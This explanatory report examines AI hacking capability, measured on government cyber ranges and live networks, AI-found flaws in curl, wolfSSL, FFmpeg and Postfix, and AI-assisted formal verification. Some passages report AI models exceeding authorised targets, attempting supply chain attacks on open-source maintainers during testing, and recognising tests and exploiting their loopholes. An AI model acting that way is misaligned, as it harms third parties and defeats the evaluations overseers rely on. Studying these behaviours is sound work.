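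The institute then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no route through that its designers deliberately left open. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

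*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to complete the test, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and cost about $50. Besides trying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its ranges before.

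Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. The institute gave the models more access to the internal network than it intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started as intruders who had already got inside, so the result is weaker evidence of their ability to break in from outside. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. Designing a network and attacking it are different jobs, so the comparison in some news coverage between the five-hour run and the five months of building is meaningless. The test also cannot rank the leading developers, because only OpenAI's models have taken it so far.

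Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested people and AI on the same live university network, which had about 8,000 machines. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The participants were ten professionals, six existing AI agents and the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among several agents and checks their findings automatically.

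The AI agents were better at searching the network systematically and pursuing several attacks at once. Some versions of ARTEMIS also cost less, at $18 an hour compared with $60 for a professional. But an agent and a person may not accomplish the same amount in an hour, so the cost per confirmed flaw would be a better comparison. The human experts raised fewer false alarms and were better at using programs that require clicking through windows and menus.

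The false alarms seem to contradict Cloudflare's experience with Mythos Preview. This may be partly because the models improved between late 2025 and May 2026, but the tasks were also different. Someone checking their own software can try a suspected exploit on a private copy, while an agent on a live university network often has to judge it from the outside. AI probably loses more of its advantage over people where it can't test its guesses safely.

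Companies also need professional testers, whether human or AI, to attack only the systems they have permission to attack, though this limit matters little to criminals. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in OpenAI's tests and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. However, Astra did attempt supply chain attacks against open source maintainers in other testing.

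### How fast is AI improving?

One measure of AI progress is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The firm Lyptus Research used this measure with help from ten professional security experts. In early 2026, the best models it tested, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. This task length had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

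*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the AI Security Institute shortened its own estimate of the doubling time from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The length of the tasks would almost triple in a year at the first rate and grow nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though the institute was unsure whether this was the start of a faster trend.

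These trends describe a 50% success rate. That rate is more useful to an attacker, who can often try again after a failure, than to a company that needs to trust the first answer it gets about whether its network is safe.

The results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model may use. When the institute raised the limit on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount, and the institute saw no sign of a ceiling. A model that fails a test may therefore have been given too few tokens. The institute says more time, more tokens or different instructions might have turned GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy into successes.

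A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, roughly the price of an hour and a half of a professional's time in Lin and colleagues' study. A human expert would also get further with a larger budget, but would spend it much faster than the model would.

Newer models do better even with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. GLM-5.2, the best model the institute had tested by the summer of 2026 that anyone can download and run, performed about as well as the leading private models of four to seven months earlier.

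### What happens when someone is watching?

Companies with good security try to keep intruders out, and they also have people and programs that look for suspicious activity and cut off any intruder they notice. The Last Ones range had no defenders, and a model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The Zero Energy range had automated security controls but no team to watch and respond. A model could therefore complete either range with an attack that a real security team would have stopped within minutes.

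The limited evidence suggests that AI has improved less at staying hidden. Irregular gave Astra and Sol short tasks in three areas. Astra averaged 100% in both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from Sol's 94% and 85%. In evasion, which usually means avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Without human scores on the same tasks, we can't say whether AI or human attackers are better at hiding.

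In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers at the policy institute RAND argue that future tests should include active defenders, because attacks on a passive system may soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. They also saw one model save time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. A test that starts with a clean network would miss this, although a real network may still contain what an earlier intruder left behind.

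Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. In a hacking test, exploiting a loophole is especially hard to distinguish from genuine success. A model that gets in through the testers' mistake has done what an attacker would do, but it hasn't shown that it could defeat the defences the testers meant to measure.

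## Has software written and checked by people held up against AI?

The second claim in the arms-race argument was that software secured by people alone cannot resist AI-driven attack. The fairest test is software that its developers have maintained unusually well. In 2026, AI systems searched several such projects for vulnerabilities, and some of the maintainers wrote frankly about the results.

### What counts as resisting attack

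People use "secure" for at least three different standards:

1. **Free of flaws.** The program has no vulnerabilities at all.
2. **Unexploitable.** The program has flaws, but nobody can build an exploit that works against a normal installation.
3. **Not worth attacking.** Someone could build an exploit, but it would cost more than the attacker would gain.

No search can prove that a program is free of flaws, because it may miss the places where the flaws are. Whether a program is unexploitable depends partly on its purpose. A crash in a video player is a nuisance, but anyone who can remotely crash a mail server can stop email delivery.

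Most software has probably been safe, at best, only because finding its flaws wasn't worth the effort. When only a few experts could find a subtle flaw, and needed months to do it, many programs were safe because those experts spent their time on other things. Software can lose this protection even if its code doesn't change. The search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $20,000.

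### curl

curl transfers data over the internet, usually as a component inside other software. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, estimates that it runs in thirty billion installations, including phones, cars and medical devices. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes 176,000 lines of C that the project has rewritten about four times over, run through static analysers all the time and fuzzed for years.

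When someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl in May 2026, other AI tools as well as people had already checked the code. Over the previous eight to ten months, tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, and probably to a dozen or more CVEs.

The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, at low severity. Three of the others were limitations already described in curl's documentation, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The model found nothing in the most heavily used parts of the program and no memory-safety flaws anywhere. Its report attributed much of this to precautions curl's developers had built in, such as a maximum size for every buffer and every number the program reads. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he thinks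 AI tools in general find far more flaws than older analysers did.

The following months made this result look less favourable to careful engineering. The release that Stenberg presented in June fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. According to SecurityWeek, they included a double-free, in which a program releases the same memory twice, and two cases of use-after-free, in which it keeps using memory it has released. All three are memory-safety flaws, and some or all of them were probably in the code when Mythos Preview reported no flaws of that kind.

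October's release fixed 22 more vulnerabilities. One was only the third flaw since 2021 that the project had rated as high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). It was another use-after-free, in curl's code for HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers over one connection. A malicious server could exploit it to run code on a machine uploading a file to that server. A researcher at Anthropic found the flaw with the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for flaws. The May search had also covered HTTP/2, so it missed the flaw if the mistake was already in the code.

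The flaw would be hard to exploit. The victim has to upload about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server. The attacker has to predict how the victim's machine arranges its memory, which varies with the version of Linux and the program using curl, and then has only about 23 bytes to work with. Stenberg expects that most attempts would just crash the program. But the attack is more than theoretical, because the report included a complete set-up for reproducing it.

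curl then joined the scanner programme, and on 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 reported vulnerabilities. Four days later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 34 published reports. curl had rejected 19 of them as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. This was a snapshot, because Stenberg was publishing the reports over several days to spare the other maintainers. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts on all 45:

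| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

VulnCheck's sixth confirmed flaw may have come from another reporter, or the curl project may have revised its assessment of one. The completely wrong report described the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

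VulnCheck thinks the curl figures cast doubt on Anthropic's claims about the accuracy of its findings. The figures do show that the scanner labels far too many things as vulnerabilities, but curl's developers agreed that 41 of the 45 reports identified a mistake. The project had also recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the rejected reports might have received a CVE a year earlier. Neither count includes the HTTP/2 flaw, the most serious problem the scanner found in curl, because it was found in September, before the November batch.

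Stenberg's main complaint is that so many of the findings are odd. Users report bugs they ran into, while AI models try strange sequences of commands and combinations of options until something unexpected happens. Often nobody would use that combination. In other cases the problem would appear every time, so a programmer who made the mistake would notice at once.

This is a good argument for ignoring many of the findings, and Stenberg knows the code better than anyone. He also has a reason to want fewer of them to count, since he says the maintainers are near their limit. Thousands of applications contain curl, and the project rates severity without knowing how they use it. A combination of options that looks absurd to curl's developers might be routine in one of those applications, and an attacker only needs to find that application.

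So curl is not free of flaws. By November its team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg, while the most in any year up to mid-2025 had been 24. The HTTP/2 flaw means it was also exploitable, at least under favourable conditions. Even so, attacking it may well not have been worthwhile, because an attacker skilled enough to exploit that flaw could probably find an easier way in. VulnCheck's wider figures are consistent with this. Of 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic, it knows of only two that attackers have exploited. This is weak evidence, though, because attackers exploit very few vulnerabilities of any kind.

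### wolfSSL and FFmpeg

The encryption library wolfSSL did much worse, despite its reputation for security and its use in what Anthropic says are billions of devices. Mythos Preview found that a missing check in the library let an attacker forge certificates.

To accept a certificate, the wolfSSL library has to confirm that a trusted authority signed it. It reduces the certificate to a short fingerprint, then checks the signature against that fingerprint. wolfSSL used a field in the certificate to decide how to make the fingerprint, and the authority's key to decide how to check the signature. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the code never checked that the two matched. Some newer kinds of signature don't need a separate fingerprint, so wolfSSL correctly skipped that step for them. But if a certificate named one of the newer kinds and the authority's key was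 of an older kind, wolfSSL checked the signature against an empty fingerprint, which had no connection to the certificate's contents.

Anthropic reported the flaw on 26 March 2026, and wolfSSL released a patch on 8 April. Both rated it critical. Lutra Security's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026) reproduces the CVE entry, which lists every version from 3.12.0 onwards as affected if the newer kinds of signature are switched on. Version 3.12.0 came out in 2017. The patched version fixed 21 security problems in total, according to heise online's *Security vulnerability*.

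So until April, wolfSSL failed even the most lenient standard. An attacker would still have had to divert the victim's connection to a false site, but posing convincingly as a bank would have been well worth the effort for a criminal who could do that.

FFmpeg's 16-year-old flaw was much less dangerous, because it let an attacker write only a few bytes past the end of the memory set aside for the data. Carlini and colleagues found it in a search of several hundred runs that cost about $10,000. The same search also found flaws in FFmpeg's code for other common video formats. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for sending working patches.

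A separate flaw called PixelSmash, which became public in 2026, shows that FFmpeg can be exploited, which the 16-year-old flaw alone did not establish. Researchers used a 50-kilobyte video file to run their own code on two kinds of server, Jellyfin and Nextcloud (InfoQ, 2026). They only had to upload the file, because both servers process new videos automatically. This is evidence against FFmpeg's security whether or not AI helped find the flaw. An attack that needs one small file and no action by the victim is probably also worth the effort against at least some targets.

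### Two mail servers designed for security

curl, wolfSSL and FFmpeg all have to support a great many formats and options. Postfix and qmail are better examples of software that its authors kept simple on purpose. Wietse Venema and Daniel J. Bernstein wrote these two mail servers in the 1990s, and each divided the work among small programs with few privileges, so that a mistake in one of them would do limited damage.

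AI systems found flaws in Postfix in at least four rounds during 2026. In May, Postfix fixed a bug that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in a component that no local or remote user can reach. Postfix's design is meant to keep such bugs out of attackers' reach.

The later rounds were more serious. In July the security firm Qualys, using Mythos Preview, found defects that Postfix (2026) classed as "medium-impact". Some let an outsider interrupt the service, and others let someone who already had access to the machine corrupt memory. Postfix (2026) announced that OpenAI's security team contributed to the August round, in which some defects let an attacker interrupt the service or bypass a policy. In *Postfix stable release 3.11.6 and legacy releases*, James (2026) told a security mailing list that the August defects allowed denial of service at most, a little milder than Venema's announcement. In September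 Postfix fixed a flaw that allowed one email to be smuggled inside another, but only when a feature that is off by default was turned on.

By these accounts, the worst an outsider could do with Postfix's flaws was stop the mail or bypass a rule. An attacker who only wants to interrupt a mail server can often do so by flooding it with traffic, so the flaws probably didn't make Postfix a much more attractive target. Systems from two leading AI companies had searched its code, and Postfix did better than any of the other three projects.

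A judgement that a flaw is harmless can go out of date, as it did with qmail. In 2005 Georgi Guninski published three vulnerabilities in the mail program. They required far more memory than it was then likely to get, and Bernstein left them unfixed because he didn't think anyone could exploit them in a default installation. Fifteen years later, human researchers remotely exploited one of them in a default installation.

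AI has also audited a modified version of qmail that another developer maintains. Pham (2026), in *We Asked Claude to Audit Sagredo's qmail. It found a RCE*, reports that Claude needed one prompt and 101 minutes to find a flaw and write an exploit that ran commands on the server. The faulty code entered the modified version in October 2024, so the audit is not evidence of how Bernstein's original would do, but it does show that a later addition can undo the benefits of a careful design.

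### How long flaws survive

curl has unusually good records of this, because Stenberg traces every confirmed vulnerability back to the change that introduced it. For the first 161, the median time until a fix was 2,583 days, or just over seven years, according to Stenberg (2024), in *A twenty-five years old curl bug*. By 2025 the median had fallen to about six years, while the average was about eight, as Stenberg (2025) found. The oldest lasted almost 25 years, as Stenberg, posting as bagder, announced in 2026.

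Flaws that last this long accumulate. *A curl mountain movie* (Stenberg, 2026) counts how many of the 206 curl vulnerabilities known by June 2026 were present in each past release. Version 7.34.0, released in 2013, had the most, with 101, and its developers presumably knew of none of them at the time.

| Software | Flaws | Age when found or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| curl | First 161 vulnerabilities | Median of 7 years |
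| wolfSSL | Forged certificates | More than 8 years |
| FFmpeg | Too many slices in a frame | 16 years |
| Postfix | August 2026 defects | More than half at least 20 years |
| OpenBSD | Remote crash | 27 years |

The Postfix figure comes from Venema's announcement, which Debian (2026) quotes. Only the curl figure covers every vulnerability the project had confirmed. The single flaws in wolfSSL, FFmpeg and OpenBSD became well known because they were serious, surprising or very old, so they are weak evidence of what is typical.

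Even the curl figure is incomplete, because it leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, some of which will turn out to be older still. The age of flaws when they are found also tends to rise as a project gets older, and Stenberg (2017) points out that better tools find old problems that earlier ones missed. A batch of 20-year-old flaws may therefore reflect better searching rather than worsening code. Nobody can yet say how safe the code curl's developers write today is, because, judging by the past, half of its flaws will take six years or more to be found.

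### Why careful people miss flaws

Like the OpenBSD flaw, many of these flaws depend on pieces of code that look harmless on their own. In wolfSSL, a reviewer could read either the step that skipped the fingerprint or the step that checked older signatures and find nothing wrong.

curl had a similar problem with a full stop. Websites can store small pieces of data called cookies on a user's machine, and a site may share its cookies with related addresses. No site should be able to set a cookie for everything that ends in "co.uk", because it would then go to thousands of unrelated British sites. curl asks a separate library whether an ending is shared in this way. The library gave the right answer for "co.uk" but not for "co.uk." with a full stop at the end, which is also a valid way to write an internet address. curl therefore accepted a cookie that it should have refused. Whoever wrote the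 check had to know how a different team's library treated an unusual spelling.

In other cases the code was safe when it was written, and a later change made it dangerous. FFmpeg's use of a special number for "no slice" dates from 2003, but according to Carlini and colleagues it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it. Anyone making such a change has to know every assumption the old code depends on, and often nobody wrote those assumptions down.

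People also miss bugs that appear only in rare states, because they test what they expect to happen. The HTTP/2 flaw in curl appeared only if the server paused an upload, sent part of a reply and then cancelled the transfer while keeping the connection open, and the application then cleaned up in a particular order. Ordinary servers don't behave like this. The security firm Aisle, whose AI-assisted work has led to 35 curl CVEs, told SecurityWeek that the easy bugs in curl were found long ago. It finds the remaining ones in places like old protocols, reused connections and forgotten code.

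The amount of code is another problem for human reviewers. curl's source code has 660,000 words, which Stenberg notes is 12% more than *War and Peace*, and 573 people wrote the parts that are still in use. Reviewers mostly read new changes. Few people have a reason to reread a function that has worked for 20 years, and fewer still would check it against the relevant internet standard. An AI system can reread everything whenever its operator is willing to pay. Stenberg adds that these systems detect where the code contradicts its own comments, a protocol's rules or another library's documentation.

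Yet Stenberg has not seen an AI system report a new kind of vulnerability in curl, only more examples of mistakes that people already understand. This suggests that human engineers missed these flaws mainly because they lacked the time and patience to look everywhere, rather than the skill to find them. The reason makes little difference to defence against attacks, since no project can afford enough human experts to reread all its code every month.

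### Audits that find nothing

The published cases probably make careful software look weaker than it is, because an AI company gets far more attention for finding a 27-year-old flaw in a famous system than for a search that finds nothing. Anthropic had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects by May 2026, but its update from that month gives the number of flaws the model found and not the number of projects in which it found none.

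Clean results can also mislead by making software look safer than it is. Stenberg's account of the May search is valuable because he published a nearly empty report. Many readers could have taken it as proof that curl was safe, but more flaws came to light within weeks. Aisle advertises a similar result in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Aisle sells audits, so it has an interest in making the comparison, but it is still true that a clean audit shows only that one system, with one budget and one set of instructions, found nothing.

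Attackers publish neither kind of result. An auditor could run a much better test by announcing a list of projects and a budget for each before starting, then reporting on all of them, including those where it found nothing.

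## Can engineers build software that has no flaws to find?

No search can show that a program is free of flaws, so engineers can also build software in which a whole class of flaw cannot occur or cannot do much damage. They can choose a memory-safe language, isolate the parts of a program from each other, expose less code to outsiders, or prove mathematically that the code does what it should.

### Memory-safe languages

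A programmer who copies data from memory in C has to remember to check the limits, whereas a memory-safe language checks them automatically. If OpenSSL's programmers had used one, a request for 500 characters of a five-letter word would have caused an error instead of revealing 495 characters of other data.

Java and Python are memory-safe, but they keep track of memory while the program runs, which makes them a poor choice for most operating systems and video software. Rust moves much of that work to the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. The compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects any program that might use memory after releasing it. The HTTP/2 flaw in curl was a use of memory after its release.

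Google now writes much of Android's new low-level code in Rust, while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. In November 2025 the company reported that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76% in 2019. It had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. Google estimated a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines for its C and C++ code.

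The comparison probably makes Rust look safer than it is, because people have had much longer to search the C code. But even if Google has found only one in a hundred of the memory-safety flaws in its Rust code, its rate of such flaws would still be 50 times lower than in C and C++.

Rust's guarantee has a deliberate gap. Some jobs, such as controlling hardware or calling a C library, need operations that the compiler can't check. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe" and take responsibility for them. Google says about 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. In December 2025 the Linux kernel received its first CVE for Rust code, in a driver that passes messages between Android programs. An unsafe block removed an item from a list on the mistaken assumption that nothing else could be changing the item's links at that moment, and this caused a crash. Reviewers at least know where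 to concentrate, since a memory-safety flaw in Rust has to involve an unsafe block somewhere.

Memory safety also doesn't prevent other kinds of mistake. Rust would have made OpenBSD's developers decide what should happen when the list of holes is empty, but if they had assumed it could never be empty, the machine could still have crashed. A Rust version of wolfSSL with the same missing check would have accepted the same forged certificates.

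### Translating old code

The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of C, too many to rewrite by hand. Programs that translate C into Rust line by line have existed for years, but they mostly produce unsafe Rust, which can keep the original flaws. C code doesn't specify which part of a program owns a piece of memory, so the translator has to infer it from how the rest of the program uses that memory. Language models are better suited to this than fixed rules.

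In February 2026 Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird web browser project, described using AI coding tools to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The work took about two weeks and produced some 25,000 lines. Kling directed it closely and required the old and new versions to give identical output. An AI system has also converted the widely used compression library zlib from C to Lean, a language in which programmers can prove things about their code. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, reports that the new version passed zlib's test suite.

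Passing the old tests is useful but limited evidence that a translation is correct, because tests rarely include the strange inputs that attackers try. This matters less for memory safety than for other properties, since the Rust compiler's rules apply to every input. A translation that removes memory-safety flaws can still add logic flaws. For example, a translated encryption library might handle ordinary certificates perfectly but treat a malformed one differently from the original.

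### Isolation and smaller targets

Isolation limits what an attacker gains from a flaw but doesn't remove the flaw. Engineers divide a program into parts with separate memory and give each part only the permissions it needs, a principle called least privilege. Postfix and browser sandboxes both work this way. If Irregular had left the sandbox on in its browser test, GPT-6 Astra would have needed a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

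The guarantee depends on the barrier, which is also software and can have flaws of its own. On most machines, the operating system's kernel enforces the barrier. An attacker who took over one isolated program could use some of the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI reported to get out of it. Isolation was a stronger defence when finding a second flaw took an expert months. Isolation also can't protect whatever the compromised part needs for its job. For example, an attacker who controls the part of a mail program that displays messages can read them.

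Engineers can also give attackers less code to attack. Heartbleed was in a feature that most websites didn't need but OpenSSL enabled by default. The project's advisory told operators who couldn't upgrade to rebuild the library without it. Anyone who had done so earlier would have been safe from Heartbleed, however skilled the attacker, without knowing the flaw existed. But somebody usually wants the feature; curl, for example, supports many protocols because people use them.

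Both ideas favour a small, trustworthy barrier with everything else outside it. The best-known example is the microkernel seL4, which does little more than keep programs apart and pass messages between them. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs, so it is small enough that people have proved it correct.

### What a proof establishes

Formal verification starts with a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the code must do. For a compression program, part of it might be:

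```
for every file f smaller than 1 GiB and every compression level c:
    decompress(compress(f, c)) = f
```

According to de Moura, the AI system proved a property of lean-zip, its Lean version of zlib. In simplified form, the property is that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original.

Testing could never establish the property, because there are too many possible files to try. A proof covers all of them at once. One common method is induction, in which the author shows that the property holds for an empty file, and then that if it holds for every file of a given length, it also holds for files one byte longer. It must then hold for files of every length. A proof about a real program may need millions of small steps, and a person checking them would soon make mistakes. In a machine-checked proof, a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step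 follows from the ones before.

In 2009, a team announced it had proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel always behaves as its specification requires. The work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of an essay by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann. DARPA later tested seL4 in an unmanned helicopter. Security testers who already controlled one part of the helicopter's computer could not break into the rest.

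At the same rate, verifying curl's 176,000 lines would take about 400 person-years. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why such proofs are rare. They are expensive; some older languages, such as COBOL, may lack an exact mathematical definition to reason from; and users may not adopt verified code.

### AI makes proofs cheaper

Language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker can verify their output automatically and reliably. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

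Lean (2026), a presentation about the Lean language, gives an example of AI saving time. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. Much like Rust's, this borrow checker is the part of the compiler that enforces rules about which parts of a program may use which data. Sergey wrote 39,000 lines with Claude's help in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies.

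The largest project so far covers ordinary C libraries that were not designed to be formally verified. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the usual defences are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs.

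The researchers started with existing tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each library in the project has one or more short test programs that pass the fuzzer's input to the library. A fuzzer tries only some of the possible inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned each test into a claim that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Claude proved this for 239 test programs in a few weeks, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs.

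*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports 180 million lines of proofs. At the seL4 team's pace of about 10,000 lines per person-year, writing that many would have taken 18,000 person-years. That figure overstates the saving, because machine-written proofs need not be concise and "never crashes" is a much simpler property to prove than the full behaviour of a kernel. Still, nobody would have attempted the project by hand.

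Trying to prove that flawed code is safe also tends to expose the flaw, because the proof fails where the code is wrong. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). They included CVE-2026-56132, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to change the code first, the proof covers only the repaired version, so it gives users little assurance until the maintainers accept the repair and users install it.

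The guarantee has other limits:

- It covers only the parts of a library that the test program uses, in the way the test program uses them. An application may call the same library differently.
- The researchers proved things about machine instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor that few phones or servers contain. Other processors need a different compiled version, which might behave differently.
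- The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time and includes all its libraries in a single file. Many real programs do neither.

Other projects are closing some of these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most servers. As in the 123-library project, the proof is about the compiled program, so a compiler mistake can't undermine it.

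AI has also proved more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that, in the same work, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove that the code of the messaging app Signal provides several of the protections its protocol is designed to provide. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs apply to Signal's unmodified code, compiled for the type of processor in most phones.

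### Would proofs end the arms race?

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that engineers might be able to build software without flaws for attackers to find. If AI makes proofs easy enough to produce, security may no longer depend on patching vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. Galois sells verification, but its argument is serious because even an attacker with a better AI can't find a flaw that a valid proof has ruled out.

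The flaws that AI systems and people have already found give some idea of how much would be left:

| Flaw | In a memory-safe language | With a proof of no crashes or memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Error instead of a leak | Ruled out |
| FFmpeg, too many slices | Crash instead of a bad write | Ruled out |
| curl, HTTP/2 | Ruled out | Ruled out, if the proof covers that sequence of events |
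| OpenBSD, remote crash | Could still crash | Ruled out |
| curl, cookies for "co.uk." | Still there | Still there |
| wolfSSL, forged certificates | Still there | Still there |

The wolfSSL flaw was probably the most serious of the six after Heartbleed, and it never crashed the program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. A proof can rule out such a flaw only if somebody makes the rule explicit. For wolfSSL, the rule might be that the library accepts a certificate only if a trusted authority signed its contents. That is easy to write in English, but a specification must also define "trusted", "signed" and "contents" for every kind of certificate.

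Formal verification can be worth the effort even for business rules. The blockchain company Category proved that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fees, and reports that formal verification can find bugs that leading AI models miss. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, with little help from AI. But it covered a mathematical model of the design, so the code could still differ from the model.

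Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's programs and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that this doesn't establish that the code is correct. If a model chooses both the property to prove and the proof, it may prove something true but unimportant.

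Even a well-chosen property can leave out what an attacker would try. The lean-zip property covers files that the program compressed itself, but not a malicious archive built by hand.

A specification can also describe the wrong thing. Anthropic's project included an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it matches a mathematical description of CPython, the standard version. The proof couldn't show whether that description was accurate, which is why verified software still needs testing. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the interpreter and CPython, and 99.95% gave the same result. OpenNET describes the differences as known edge cases.

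### Flaws around the proof

Flaws turn up in the systems that verified code runs on and exchanges data with. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of a test that used Claude to attack lean-zip. The test found no memory errors in the program's own code in 105 million runs, a very good result for software that reads compressed files. It did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs.

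A similar case led to a public dispute between Cryspen, which makes the partly verified encryption library libcrux, and Symbolic Software, a cryptography consultancy. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a bug in an internal layer of libcrux that made the library produce wrong results. Cryspen replies in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that over a decade, bugs have repeatedly appeared in the unverified code around its verified components, while large verified components have remained free of them. Symbolic Software disputes this and says the verified code also had bugs.

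If Cryspen is right, its experience is good evidence that proofs work. But when the library corrupts a user's data, the harm is the same even if the mistake was in an adjacent layer, and a company that advertises a product as verified should expect customers to think the whole product is verified. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines another such product. Its makers had announced that they would formally verify all its core components, but the work established strong properties only for certain parts. Keles (2026), who is optimistic about formal verification, complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

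The hardware may also not work as a proof assumes. In 2018 researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two families of attack that exploit the way processors save time by running instructions before it is clear whether they will be needed. The attacks let one program read another's data even if neither contained a programming mistake. A proof that assumed the processor kept the two programs apart was still mathematically valid, but that assumption was false for the affected processors.

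### When the mathematics fails

Encryption, like any proof about encrypted messages, relies on an even deeper assumption, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. A proof can show that a program carries out an encryption method correctly, but the data still won't be safe if someone breaks the method.

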